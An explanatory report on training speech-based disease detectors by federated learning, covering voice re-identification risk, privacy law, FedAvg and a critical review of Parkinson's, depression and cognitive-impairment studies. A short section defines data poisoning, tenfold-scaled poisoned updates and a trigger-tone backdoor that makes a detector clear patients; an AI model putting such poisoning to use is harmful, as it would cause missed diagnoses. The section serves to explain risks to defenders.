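# Federated Learning on Health Speech Data and the Risk of Data Poisoning

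## How hospitals can train a speech model without sharing recordings

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by several organisations, without moving the data. Each organisation trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends only the updated copy to a central server. The server combines the copies and sends the result back for another round of training. This is useful for hospitals because a model that detects Parkinson's disease or depression from speech needs more recordings than one clinic usually has, and sharing recordings of patients' voices raises privacy concerns.

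Health speech data are recordings of speech or voice, or features computed from them, that are linked to a person's health. Keeping these data at each hospital has drawbacks. The shared model may perform worse than one trained on all the data in one place, and the copies of the model sent between the hospitals and the server may still reveal something about patients. Whoever runs the server also cannot listen to the recordings, and so has trouble noticing when one hospital's data are wrong, whether by accident or on purpose.

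### What speech shows about health

Clinicians distinguish voice from speech. Voice is the sound the larynx and resonating cavities produce, as in a held vowel. Speech is that sound after the tongue, lips and jaw have shaped it. Bensoussan, Sigaras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridge2AI-Voice*, the documentation of a North American dataset of voice features and clinical records, that a stroke can slur a patient's words and leave the voice normal. An international panel of 24 specialists sorts signs of disease into levels that run from breathing through voice and articulation to language, according to the summary of its work in Neuroscience News' *Teaching AI to “Listen” for Disease*.

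Parkinson's disease affects speech at several of these levels. According to the review *Motor symptoms of Parkinson’s disease*, pitch and loudness flatten early, the voice becomes breathy or hoarse, and consonants become less precise. *Longitudinal Evaluation of Dysarthria Progression in Patients with Parkinson’s Disease* reports that around 89% of patients develop some speech disorder. *Integrating acoustic, prosodic, and phonological features for automatic Alzheimer’s detection* covers studies showing that people with Alzheimer's disease tend to speak more slowly and with less melody, and that the slowness goes together with trouble retrieving words. Depression lowers pitch and makes speech monotonous, while anxiety raises pitch. Bensoussan and colleagues add that much of the psychiatric research uses small samples recorded without a standard method.

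Few of these signs are specific to one illness. Long pauses occur in Parkinson's, Alzheimer's, depression and schizophrenia, as *Impact of Amazonian dance on speech performance in people with Parkinson's disease* notes when explaining its choice of measures. The specialist panel therefore calls pause length a "vocal measure" and reserves "vocal biomarker" for a measure that clinical validation has linked to a particular condition. A model that separates patients from healthy volunteers in one study has not yet met that standard.

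### Why a recording is hard to anonymise

A hospital can't anonymize a voice recording the way it can a table of blood results, by deleting names and coarsening birth dates, because the same sound carries both signs of illness and the speaker's identity. A founder interviewed for *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups* said, "I can't change the voice because… then it's not useful." The words can also identify the speaker. A patient who talks freely may mention a spouse, a street or an employer, and Bensoussan and colleagues hold back transcripts and spectrograms of all free-speech tasks until someone has reviewed them.

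*Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets* (Wiepert, Malin and colleagues, 2024) tests how easily a stranger could put a name to a voice. The team gave a speaker-recognition model a large set of named voices from celebrity interviews and used it to look for five of those speakers among a few hundred unnamed ones. At 100,000 comparisons, the model made about 0.02 false matches for every true one, so nearly every match was right. At six million comparisons, it made 1.41, so a match was more likely wrong than right. The team concluded that the practical risk appears small, which is fair for an attacker who knows nothing except the sound of the voice.

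Many attackers would know more. In *CANDOR*, a catalogue of 61 speech corpora for research on dysarthria (impaired articulation caused by a disorder of the nerves or muscles used in speech), Muller, Roberts and colleagues (2026) ran the same method on three corpora that each contain a single patient. Among about 2,300 other speakers, two of the patients were hard to pick out, but 82% of the matches for the third were correct. Once the search narrows to one candidate, the match becomes close to certain for all three. Ordinary descriptive details can narrow it that far, since the country, the diagnosis, the recruiting clinic and the date of the agreement can together point to one name on a patient list.

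The risk of identifying a speaker also depends on the speech task. In recordings from the Mayo Clinic, Wiepert and colleagues found that a held "aaah" was almost useless for identification when the attacker's named recordings were sentences, with 98.5 false matches per true one. When the attacker also had recordings of held vowels, the figure fell to 0.39. Clinics that share vowels because they seem anonymous are therefore assuming that nobody else has published vowels from the same people.

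Software can disguise a voice before a recording is released, with mixed results. In *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026) attacked two such systems, using speaker recognisers trained on speech disguised by the same system. Across nearly 5,000 volunteers, one disguised utterance was rarely enough to link a speaker to other recordings. With five utterances, fewer than a clinical session usually yields, the attack linked most speakers on every attempt.

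The founder's complaint looks overstated on clinical grounds. In *Perceptual implications of automatic anonymization in pathological speech*, Tayebi Arasteh, Afza and colleagues (2025) used a simple method that shifts the voice's resonances to anonymize recordings of 180 German speakers. Listeners identified the altered version 91% of the time and rated its quality 30 points lower on a 100-point scale, but a voice physician's blinded severity ratings barely changed for dysarthria and two other disorders. The severity finding rests on one physician and one anonymization method, which differs from those that Dufour and colleagues broke, so it remains open whether a single method can keep speech usable for diagnosis and also withstand a strong attacker.

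### What the law makes of it

European law can cover patients' speech recordings as both health data and biometric data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as published on EUR-Lex, defines "data concerning health" as personal data that reveal someone's health status, which includes a patient's recording filed with a diagnosis. "Biometric data" must result from "specific technical processing" that allows or confirms a unique identification. This includes a numerical voiceprint computed to recognise the speaker, but may not include a plain recording. Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits the use of health data and of biometric data meant for identification unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, and Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* lists others, including health care and research.

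All of this applies only while a person can be identified by means someone would reasonably be likely to use. This test is part of the EU's definition of personal data, which has been under political review. In October 2026 the EU's member governments settled their position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments want to keep the existing definition. They will next negotiate with the other EU institutions.

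In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to health care providers, insurers, clearing houses and the firms that handle patient data for them, so a company that collects voices through its own app can fall outside it. HHS, the US health department, describes two routes by which a hospital can turn patient records into data that HIPAA's privacy rule no longer restricts. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes every identifier on a fixed list, which includes "finger and voice prints". Under Expert Determination, a qualified person documents that the risk of identification is very small. Wiepert and colleagues think the second route may still be open to unaltered recordings.

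Contracts restrict sharing further. Muller and colleagues describe a collection in which 31 corpora include a total of 2,057 speakers with dysarthria. Open licences cover the recordings of 10.5% of these speakers. The recordings of about 86% fall under research-only terms without redistribution or under an outright ban, although a single large English corpus accounts for most of that share.

Federated learning addresses these limits by sending the computation to each hospital, so the recordings stay where they are. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* (Casaletto, Bernier and colleagues, 2023) describes the principle as "bring the code to the data": if the results identify nobody, they can leave the hospital even when the records cannot. Model updates may not meet this condition, because they can leak information about the recordings used to produce them. The arrangement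 also does not settle who is responsible for a mistake. Organisations that jointly decide why and how to process personal data are joint controllers under the GDPR, and each can be fully liable for harm that another causes. Federated learning does not broaden participants' consent either. Participants in one Ghanaian corpus agreed only to the training of speech recognisers, so using their recordings to detect disease would exceed that consent even if the recordings were never shared.

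### From sound to numbers

Software must turn a recording into numbers before a model can use it, and there are two common ways to do this. The older way calculates acoustic features with fixed formulas. Bensoussan and colleagues store each recording as 16,000 values per second and slide a 25-millisecond window along it in 10-millisecond steps. At each step, software calculates the energy at 201 frequencies. The results form a spectrogram, a picture of how the energy at each frequency changes over time. Grouping the frequencies into 60 bands that follow human hearing gives a mel spectrogram, and compressing this further gives mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which describe the broad shape of the spectrum. Separate routines track pitch and measure how much it varies from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next.

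The newer method uses a speech embedding, a list of numbers by which a pre-trained network represents a recording. In *Federated learning for secure development of AI models for Parkinson's disease detection*, Tayebi Arasteh, Rios-Urrego and colleagues (2023) used wav2vec 2.0, a network pre-trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks, to process recordings of people repeating "pa-ta-ka" as fast as they could. The network returns 768 numbers for each short stretch of sound. The team summarised each of the 768 over the whole recording with six statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, giving 4,608 numbers per recording. They then trained a much smaller network to distinguish patients from healthy speakers using these numbers.

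Neither form is anonymous. *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing* (2025) ranks speech attributes by how much they help identify a person. The distribution of pitch helps least, followed by linguistic style, the mix of speech sounds, and embeddings built for speaker recognition, which help most. Bensoussan and colleagues withhold speaker embeddings for this reason, and drop every second frame of the spectrograms they release.

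### One round of training

The Parkinson's study had three participants, usually called sites in federated learning. Each site held a corpus in one language: German, Spanish or Czech.

1. The server sent every site a copy of the current shared model, here the small sorting network.
2. Each site computed embeddings from its own recordings and trained its copy on them for one full pass.
3. Each site sent the changed parameters, its update, to the server. Recordings, embeddings and diagnoses stayed behind.
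4. The server averaged the three updates into a new shared model and sent it out for the next round.

The training rounds continued until the model stopped changing much. No site received another's update. The experiment simulated three hospitals inside one institution's network, so it tested the learning but not the contracts or firewalls between hospitals.

An update is large. The layer sizes in the study imply a network of about five million parameters, while the embeddings of a hundred speakers, with one recording each, contain fewer than half a million numbers.

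The standard averaging rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg. With $K$ sites, where site $k$ has $n_k$ training examples and returns parameters $w_k$ after local training, the server computes

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k, \qquad n = n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_K.$$

The same sum applies to every parameter separately. Suppose one parameter stands at 0.50 in the shared model, and three hospitals of unequal size train on it:

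| Hospital | Recordings | Weight | Value after local training | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| C | 100 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| New shared value | 1,000 | 1.0 | | 0.55 |

Hospital C's update alone would have doubled the parameter, but it had little effect on the weighted average. An unweighted average would have given 0.70, much closer to what the two smaller hospitals found. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues describe their server as averaging the parameters directly, which suggests that each of their three corpora counted for a third. Weighting by speakers would have given the German corpus 47%, because it had 176 of the 376 speakers. Weighting also requires the server to trust the count each site reports, since the server never sees the recordings.

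### Hospitals, phones and unlike data

In the cross-silo setting, a federation has perhaps three to fifty hospitals. Each is identified and under contract, has technical staff and hundreds of recordings, and can take part in every training round. In the cross-device setting, the sites are patients' phones, which number in the thousands or millions. The server picks a new sample of phones for each round, and some drop out partway because the battery runs low or the connection fails. A phone usually holds one person's voice, so all its examples may carry the same diagnosis, and its update largely reflects that person. If a hospital's updates look odd, the operator can call the hospital, but this is hardly possible with an anonymous phone.

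In both settings the data differ from site to site, and researchers call such data heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Language differs, and it can be correlated with diagnosis. In the collection of Muller and colleagues, 694 of the 695 speakers with Parkinson's speak European languages, while most speakers of the four African languages have cerebral palsy. Tasks also vary, from read sentences to voice commands to held vowels. Recording conditions differ too. The Mayo Clinic recordings come partly from cassettes and partly from DVDs, with the microphone at different distances. Even patients with the same diagnosis differ in severity. In the Parkinson's study, the Spanish-speaking patients averaged about 38 on a standard scale of motor symptoms, and the Czech patients about 20.

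Two hospitals may both use the label "moderate" for patients whose conditions differ in severity. Muller and colleagues count five clinical families of severity rating across 15 corpora, including listeners' judgements of intelligibility and patients' self-assessments. They do not convert one type of rating into another because they lacked speakers rated on several scales.

Heterogeneous data are a problem for FedAvg because each site's training pulls the shared model towards that site's own patients, and averaging several good local models can produce a poor model for everyone. The longer the sites train between rounds, the further their copies drift apart. A less obvious problem arises if one hospital recorded its patients in the clinic and its healthy volunteers in a quiet studio. Its copy may learn to tell the two groups apart by the sound of the room. Someone with all the audio in one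 place could hear this within minutes, but federated learning keeps the recordings at separate hospitals.

### Corrupted data and corrupted updates

Data poisoning means corrupting training examples or their labels so that the model makes errors. The simplest form is label flipping, in which the attacker changes "patient" to "healthy", or the reverse, without altering the audio. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself, for instance by multiplying it by ten before sending it, and needs no corrupted recordings. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. A detector with a backdoor might pass every ordinary test but still classify as healthy any patient whose recording begins with a certain faint tone. Usage varies, and Casaletto and colleagues use "model poisoning" for both corrupted data and corrupted updates.

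Casaletto and colleagues note that models can also be poisoned unintentionally, and speech corpora contain plenty of honest mistakes. When Muller and colleagues audited their collection, they found duplicate recordings and two speakers listed as healthy in one file and dysarthric in another. Five of the duplicates were in PC-GITA, the Spanish-language corpus used as one of the three sites in the Parkinson's study, though nothing suggests that they affected its results. The auditors found these errors because they had the files and could decode the audio. A federated server can't check for them this way because it receives millions of parameters from each site instead of recordings, and one site's bad data can damage the model that all the others use.

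### Reading the results

The accuracy of a disease-detection model is the share of people it classifies correctly. This measure is misleading when few people are ill. If 10 of 100 people are ill, a model that calls everyone healthy is 90% accurate. Its sensitivity, the share of patients it correctly flags, is 0%, while its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears, is 100%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, here 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. The Parkinson's corpora contain as many healthy speakers as patients, so accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal for them. The two can differ in a screening clinic, where most people are healthy.

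Most detectors output a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a score counts as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more patients but also wrongly flags more healthy people. The area under the curve (AUC) measures performance without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person, so chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model with a good AUC can still do badly in use if the threshold that suits one hospital does not suit another.

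Models that transcribe speech are scored with a different measure, word error rate, which is the number of words the model got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. If a patient says "My physician wrote out a prescription" and the model writes "My position wrote a prescription", it has made two errors in six words, or 33%. Insertions can push the rate above 100%. For Mandarin, which is written without spaces between words, researchers count characters instead. One Mandarin model that Muller and colleagues tested had a character error rate of 4.72% on synthetic speech in healthy voices and 33.73% on recordings of seven people with dysarthria.

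## Disease detection: local, central and federated training compared

To measure how federated learning affects model quality, researchers train three models and test them on the same people. The local model uses only one hospital's recordings, as a hospital without partners would have to. The central model uses every hospital's recordings, gathered in one place, and serves as a benchmark even where the law would forbid pooling them. The federated model uses the same recordings but leaves them at the hospitals. A hospital has little reason to join a federation if the federated model performs no better than its local one. If the federated model performs much worse than the central one, it may be worth negotiating access to the data so that it can be pooled.

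Speech researchers began publishing comparisons of local, central and federated training in 2022, and the results so far are mixed. Small sites often benefit from joining federated training, and the federated model sometimes performs nearly as well as a centrally trained one. But sensitivity and specificity can shift sharply at individual sites even when accuracy barely changes. Some early figures also come from tests that were too easy.

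### Parkinson's disease

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues ran all three kinds of training on their Spanish, German and Czech corpora, which have 100, 176 and 100 speakers. Every model had the same architecture and was trained on the same wav2vec 2.0 embeddings. For ten-fold cross-validation, the team divided the speakers into ten groups, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, rotating until every group had been the test group. They did this five times, so each figure below averages 50 test results. Each speaker contributed a single set of numbers, so nobody could appear in both the training and the test data.

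| Test language | Training | Accuracy | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Local | 77.0% | 0.779 | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| | Central | 82.0% | 0.806 | 78.4% | 85.6% |
| | Federated | 83.2% | 0.836 | 77.2% | 89.2% |
| German | Local | 74.8% | 0.732 | 76.3% | 73.2% |
| | Central | 78.9% | 0.775 | 83.1% | 74.8% |
| | Federated | 75.8% | 0.771 | 90.8% | 60.8% |
| Czech | Local | 70.3% | 0.684 | 64.8% | 76.4% |
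| | Central | 77.8% | 0.776 | 74.0% | 82.0% |
| | Federated | 76.0% | 0.782 | 62.0% | 90.8% |

Federated training was about six points more accurate than local training for both Spanish and Czech, and both differences were statistically significant. The gain was smallest for German, the largest corpus, at one point, and could easily be due to chance. German was also the only language where federated training did significantly worse than central training, by 3.1 points.

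The central and federated models differ more in the kinds of mistakes they make than in accuracy. For the 88 German patients and 88 healthy German speakers, the central model's error rates correspond to about 15 missed patients and 22 false alarms, compared with 8 missed patients and 34 false alarms for the federated model. In Czech, the federated model would miss more of the 50 patients than the central model (19 compared with 13) but raise fewer false alarms (5 compared with 9). Compared with local training, federated training raised Czech accuracy by nearly six points but slightly lowered sensitivity, so a Czech clinic using the model for screening would not have caught more patients.

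Federated and central training have almost the same AUC for German and Czech, so the federated model still ranks patients above healthy speakers about as well as the central one. The scores seem to have shifted relative to the threshold, upwards for German speakers and downwards for Czech ones. One possible cause is batch normalisation, in which each layer of the network rescales its inputs using averages collected during training. Blending those averages across three languages could shift all of one language's scores. The study did not test this explanation.

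If the threshold is the problem, each hospital could set its own using local recordings kept out of training. This takes little extra work, but it requires enough patients to set the threshold reliably, and the hospitals that most need a shared model are those with few patients.

The reported accuracies are also less precise than their decimal places imply. With 100 speakers and an accuracy around 80%, the margin of error is about eight points either way, so the lack of a significant gap between federated and central training for Spanish and Czech is weak evidence that no gap exists. The significance test overstates how certain the differences are, because it treats the 50 results as independent even though they reuse the same speakers. The study supports the more modest claim that a federated model can learn something useful from corpora in three languages without pooling them.

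Later work on Parkinson's speech has focused on differences between sites. Quan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FedOcw*, proposed an optimised form of federated learning for detecting the disease across languages. Kolekar, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Speech Encoder Fine-Tuning for Multilingual Cross Site Parkinson’s Speech Classification*, examined how poorly detection can work at the worst-served site. Their three sites had Italian read speech, English speech recorded on a smartphone, and sustained vowels collected over the telephone. They kept the speakers in the training and test data separate. They also retrained the upper layers of wav2vec 2.0, whereas the 2023 study trained only a small network on top of it.

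With FedAvg's usual weights, the best training round gave an overall accuracy of 85.5%, but balanced accuracy at the worst site was 47.2%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who saw only the overall figure could wrongly conclude that the model was ready for all three clinics. The reported mean balanced accuracy is also 85.5%, which can't be a plain average over the three sites because the other two would have to average more than 100%. The team may have pooled the test speakers from all sites before calculating it.

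Kolekar and colleagues tried to fix this by giving more weight to sites where the model made more errors, with a limit on how far any weight could move. After 33 rounds, their rule had reached 78.3% accuracy, against 75.6% for FedAvg weighting, and 52.8% balanced accuracy at the worst site, against 34.7%. It then stopped improving, while FedAvg weighting reached 85.5% accuracy at round 85. The fairer rule therefore ended about seven points lower in overall accuracy and still left the worst site barely above chance. It would also give more influence to a site with wrong labels, because the model would appear to make many errors there. The study compares only weighting rules and includes no local models, so it doesn't show whether the worst-served site would have done better alone.

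### Depression

The first two federated studies of depression appeared in 2022. Both used DAIC-WOZ, a set of 189 English interviews in which participants talk to an animated character controlled by a human in another room. The labels come from a depression questionnaire that participants also filled in.

BN and Abdullah (2022), in *Privacy Sensitive Speech Analysis Using Federated Learning to Assess Depression*, selected 50 depressed and 50 non-depressed participants, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. They turned the speech into spectrogram images and adapted three neural networks first trained to classify photographs. For the federated version, they divided the work among five devices on one computer network. They reported that federated training reduced accuracy by 4 to 6%, but the gap between the best averages was smaller, with 88.5% for central training and 87% for federated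 training. The corresponding figures were 93.4% and 91% for models trained only on men, and 93% and 88% for telling mild from severe depression.

Federated training also took longer. With ResNet-18, central training on the 100 participants took 253 seconds and FedAvg took 574. Across the three networks and two averaging methods, federated training took about 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as central training. These times are a poor guide to a real federation, where slow connections and idle sites would add delays. BN and Abdullah also ran the trained models on an ordinary Android phone, where each classified an image in under a tenth of a second, but they did none of the training on the phone.

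Cui, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-preserving Speech-based Depression Diagnosis via Federated Learning*, used all 189 participants, 56 of them depressed. Their central model reached 96.8% accuracy. They then simulated federations of 8, 56 and 189 sites in two ways. When they shuffled all the speech and distributed it at random, so that every site held a similar mixture, accuracy fell to 90.6%, 88.7% and 86.3% respectively. When they kept each participant's speech together at one site, it fell to 89.0%, 87.9% and 85.3%.

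The second arrangement is the realistic one, since a patient's speech is not normally spread across hospitals or phones. In that arrangement, the AUC fell much further than the accuracy, from 0.918 with central training to 0.764 with 8 sites and 0.713 with 189. Accuracy obscures much of this drop because about 70% of the participants are not depressed. In this study, unlike the Parkinson's one, federated training appears to have made the model worse at ranking depressed participants above the others.

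Neither study's results can be taken at face value, though, because of how the models were tested. Cui and colleagues cut speech into 15-second segments and split each participant's recording, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. Every speaker in the test set was therefore also in the training data, labelled with their diagnosis. A model can do well on such a test by recognising the speaker and recalling the label, without learning anything about depression. This would not help a clinic, which needs the model to work on new patients.

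BN and Abdullah used one-second windows that started a tenth of a second apart, so neighbouring windows shared 90% of their sound. They report using five-fold cross-validation but don't say whether all of one person's windows stayed in the same fold. If those windows were split across folds, the test data contained near-copies of the training data. They present their 87% as an improvement on the 74.64% in earlier work with the same dataset, but this overlap could account for some of the difference.

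Sha, Qualter and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Detection*, looked for the same problem in 25 audio studies of depression from a recent systematic review. In 12 of them, information from the test data had leaked into training or was at high risk of doing so, usually because the same speakers appeared in both. The study by Cui and colleagues is one of the 12. BN and Abdullah's was not among the 25. Twenty of the 25 used DAIC-WOZ, so any peculiarity of its 189 interviews affects most of this literature.

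The team measured the effect of repeated speakers with a deliberately simple model, which gives each recording the most common label among its five closest matches. With separate speakers in the training and test data, sensitivity was 42%. When the model could match the second half of a recording to the first half of the same one, sensitivity rose to 60%, while specificity stayed at 68%. Accuracy rose only from 65% to 67%, so a reader who checked only accuracy would hardly notice the effect. Everyone in the experiment read the same passage, and the model received one averaged set of numbers for each half. A neural network given many short segments of free speech has much more information for recognising a speaker.

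Random variation is another weakness. Across 50 training runs with different random starting points and data splits, the accuracy of this simple model ranged from 50% to 76%. Only one of the 25 studies repeated its training this way.

Sha and colleagues then tried to detect depression in the Bridge2AI-Voice data, keeping training and test speakers separate. Of about 775 people with a depression score, 100 were above the usual cut-off. None of the four kinds of model did reliably better than chance. Depression may still be detectable from speech, since the researchers had precomputed features but no raw audio, used reading and story-recall tasks without free conversation, and did not tune their models. Even so, the result makes it hard to believe that accuracies near 90% on DAIC-WOZ would hold for new patients.

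Repeated speakers also distort the measured performance loss from federated learning, probably by exaggerating it. A central model sees every voice together and can memorise them all, while averaging may wash out some of what each site's copy has memorised. The six to eleven points that Cui and colleagues lost could then partly reflect weaker speaker recognition, which doesn't matter for detecting disease. *Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs* (2026), a study of speech models in several languages, describes a similar bias in its own comparison. A few speakers appear in both its training and test data, which helps the central model more than the federated one, so the true loss is slightly smaller than the measured gap. Speakers in the test set supplied 3.5% of the central training data in that study, and all of it in the depression study.

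### Cognitive impairment

*Federated learning for cognitive impairment detection using speech data* (Blazquez-Folch, Limones Andrade and colleagues, 2025) used a far larger sample of 2,239 participants, all from one memory clinic in Barcelona. Of these, 221 were cognitively unimpaired, 1,219 had mild cognitive impairment and 799 had mild Alzheimer's dementia. Each person described a picture for about a minute and then named as many animals as possible in another minute. Software extracted 176 acoustic features from the recordings, and a small neural network learned to separate the unimpaired people from everyone else.

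The team divided these people between two virtual institutions in three ways. In the first, the institutions were equal in size and make-up. In the second, one institution had a tenth of the people. In the third, one institution had hardly any unimpaired people. For the shared model, the team combined FedAvg with a rule that gives less weight to an institution whose parameters lie far from the average. The table shows results with local training, then with federated training.

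| Scenario and site | People | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first site | 1,119 | 71% → 73% | 69% → 82% | 73% → 64% | 0.76 → 0.81 |
| 1, second site | 1,120 | 73% → 79% | 71% → 83% | 76% → 76% | 0.82 → 0.87 |
| 2, small site | 223 | 51% → 80% | 2% → 93% | 100% → 67% | 0.59 → 0.89 |
| 2, large site | 2,016 | 76% → 70% | 76% → 90% | 77% → 51% | 0.83 → 0.84 |
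| 3, site with 3% unimpaired | 1,395 | 70% → 71% | 71% → 57% | 69% → 85% | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| 3, site with 22% unimpaired | 831 | 74% → 72% | 70% → 60% | 77% → 85% | 0.81 → 0.84 |

In the second scenario, the small site's balanced accuracy rose from 51% to 80%, while the large site's fell from 76% to 70%. The abstract correctly reports that the large site kept an accuracy of 86%, but that figure is ordinary rather than balanced accuracy. About 90% of the people at the large site were impaired, so a model that flags more people as impaired scores higher on ordinary accuracy even as it misclassifies half of the unimpaired people.

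Whether this is a problem for the large site depends on how it will use the model. Its test group contained roughly 545 impaired and 60 unimpaired people. In that group, federated training would cut missed patients from about 130 to 55 but raise false alarms from about 14 to 30. A memory clinic might prefer the federated model. In the general population, the model would be useless because it would wrongly flag half of unimpaired people, who are the majority there.

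The small site's result is less impressive than it looks because its local model labelled nearly everyone unimpaired, when nine in ten people there were impaired. Almost any other model would have done better. The researchers adjusted the training settings by hand rather than tuning them systematically, and a simpler local model might have performed better with only 156 training examples. The site's test group also included only six or seven unimpaired people, so the drop in specificity from 100% to 67% means that about two more of them were wrongly labelled impaired.

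Balanced accuracy can also mislead. In the third scenario, federated training raised it by a point at the site with 3% unimpaired people, and the paper calls the result "similar". The test group there had around 365 impaired people and 11 unimpaired ones. Federated training would cause about two fewer false alarms but miss about 50 more patients. Balanced accuracy still rose because it gives the group of 11 as much weight as the group of 365.

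The AUC rose at all six sites, while sensitivity and specificity rose at some and fell at others. The results for the Czech and German speakers were similar, which again suggests that the shared model ranks people well but needs a threshold for each site. The Barcelona study has no central model, so it doesn't show how much performance federated training lost compared with central training. Its models may also have learned partly from age, since voices change with age and the unimpaired people averaged 67 years while those with dementia averaged 81.

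An earlier study, *A Comparative Analysis of Federated Learning for Speech-Based Cognitive Decline Detection* (Kalabakov, Gonzalez-Machorro and colleagues, 2024), used data that different teams had collected separately, and its results were much less encouraging. It treated three English-language datasets as three hospitals, and no speaker appeared in both the training and test data. All 279 speakers described the same picture, and the models were trained to classify them as healthy, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's. The researchers also tried personalised federated learning, in which each site trains the finished shared model a little further on its own data.

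They scored the models with the macro F1-score. For each diagnosis this combines the share of patients found with the share of positive results that are right, and it then averages over the diagnoses, with 1 as a perfect score. These are the results with one standard set of 88 acoustic features:

| Training | Pitt-ADReSS (172 speakers) | Delaware (55) | Lu (52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.778 | 0.607 | 0.495 |
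| Central | 0.792 | 0.515 | 0.454 |
| Federated | 0.367 | 0.399 | 0.345 |
| Personalised federated | 0.754 | 0.728 | 0.400 |

Plain federated training did worst at every site, and at the largest site its score was less than half that of local training. Pooling the data centrally helped only the largest site, and only slightly. Delaware's best result, 0.798, came from personalised federated learning with a larger set of features, compared with 0.718 for the best local model. Delaware's test group had 11 people, so that difference amounts to about one person.

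The datasets cover different diagnoses. Delaware has no Alzheimer's patients, and Lu's training data have no one with mild impairment. A shared model that has learned all three categories can therefore diagnose a Delaware speaker with Alzheimer's, a mistake a local model can't make. Personalisation may have recovered so much because further training at a site teaches the model which categories to expect there. These figures are for decision trees, which the server pooled instead of averaging their parameters, so they don't directly test FedAvg. Neural networks trained with FedAvg did worse than the trees throughout.

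*Multimodal AI for Alzheimer Disease Diagnosis*, a 2026 systematic review, includes a 2022 study by Meerza and colleagues whose federated model detected Alzheimer's from speech almost as well as a centrally trained one. According to the review, the study's sites were simulated from a single dataset. So for cognitive impairment, the favourable results come from studies that divided one dataset, while the unfavourable result comes from datasets with different origins.

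### What keeping the data local costs

Studies of other medical data help show which of these results are typical. Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models*, reviewed 160 health studies published up to March 2024, mostly of medical images and patient records. Central training was more accurate than decentralised training, which includes federated learning, in 78% of comparisons, but had a higher AUC in only 51%. Decentralised training was more accurate than local training in 83% of comparisons.

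The differing results for accuracy and AUC are consistent with both the Parkinson's study and what happened in Barcelona. The review isn't conclusive for speech, because its 8,149 comparisons average about 50 per study, and studies with more comparisons carry more weight. But it suggests that the Parkinson's result is typical and that the collapse Kalabakov and colleagues saw came from unusually mismatched sites.

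When central and decentralised training both scored at least 0.80, the median gap between them was 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. When decentralised training reached that score but local training did not, the median gap was 7.6 to 27 points. A hospital that can't share recordings can't use central training, so the second comparison is the relevant one.

Federated training occasionally beats central training. In *Unlocking In-Context Learning in Audio-Language Models from Decentralized Medical Audio* (2026), federated training across seven institutional sites reached 71.6% accuracy, compared with 65.4% for central training. Both models learned from pseudo-labels generated by the training procedure itself. The paper attributes the difference to learning separately from each institution's recordings, which kept the model from fitting one overall grouping of the data too closely. If that is right,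 central training could get the same benefit by processing the recordings institution by institution, and the result would be more relevant to choosing a training method than to deciding where to keep the data.

Federated training probably falls further behind central training when each site is a single patient. Hinchliffe, Hiden and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and personalisation*, tested this with Parkinson's disease, though they used walking data and not speech. They predicted the severity of motor symptoms in 89 patients who had worn a motion sensor at home. The federated model predicted a score near 40 for almost everyone. The correlation between its predictions and the true scores was 0.17, compared with an already weak 0.26 for the central model. The average error did not reflect this difference, as it was 10.43 points with central training and 10.22 with federated training.

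Personalised versions of the model cut the average error to 4.83. The problem of repeated people applies here too, because the researchers tested each personalised model on other days from the same patient. Each patient had one severity score per visit, which served as the label for all seven days of recording, so a model could do well by learning the patient's usual score. That might be acceptable for following a known patient over time, but it does not show how well the model would assess a new patient.

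These comparisons favour federated learning most clearly for a small hospital with similar partners and no legal way to pool data. A large hospital has less to gain, and the shared model may raise more false alarms among its healthy patients, or miss more of the sick ones, than the hospital's own model did. Before adopting a shared model, any hospital would need to check the model's sensitivity and specificity on its own patients and probably reset the threshold. Where patients have consented to pooling and the law allows it, central training still looks slightly better, and it lets researchers listen to the recordings.

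### The limits of simulated federations

All of these speech studies simulated their federations. In each, the same researchers prepared the data, chose the model and ran every site. Blazquez-Folch and colleagues acknowledge that their two virtual institutions shared one clinic's tablets, quiet room, diagnostic team and noise-reduction software, so the sites differed only in how many participants they had and how many of those were impaired. Real hospitals would also differ in equipment, patients, diagnostic habits and label quality. The authors call for trials with five to ten institutions that use different devices and languages.

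The Parkinson's corpora come from different countries, but their designers balanced patients with healthy speakers of similar ages and recorded everyone in noise-controlled conditions. A neurology clinic's own archive would contain mostly patients, and any recordings of healthy speakers might come from elsewhere. *A Systematic Review of Federated and Cloud Computing Approaches* (2025) finds similar limitations in mental health research, where most federated studies use small or synthetic datasets and few deal with sites that drop out during training.

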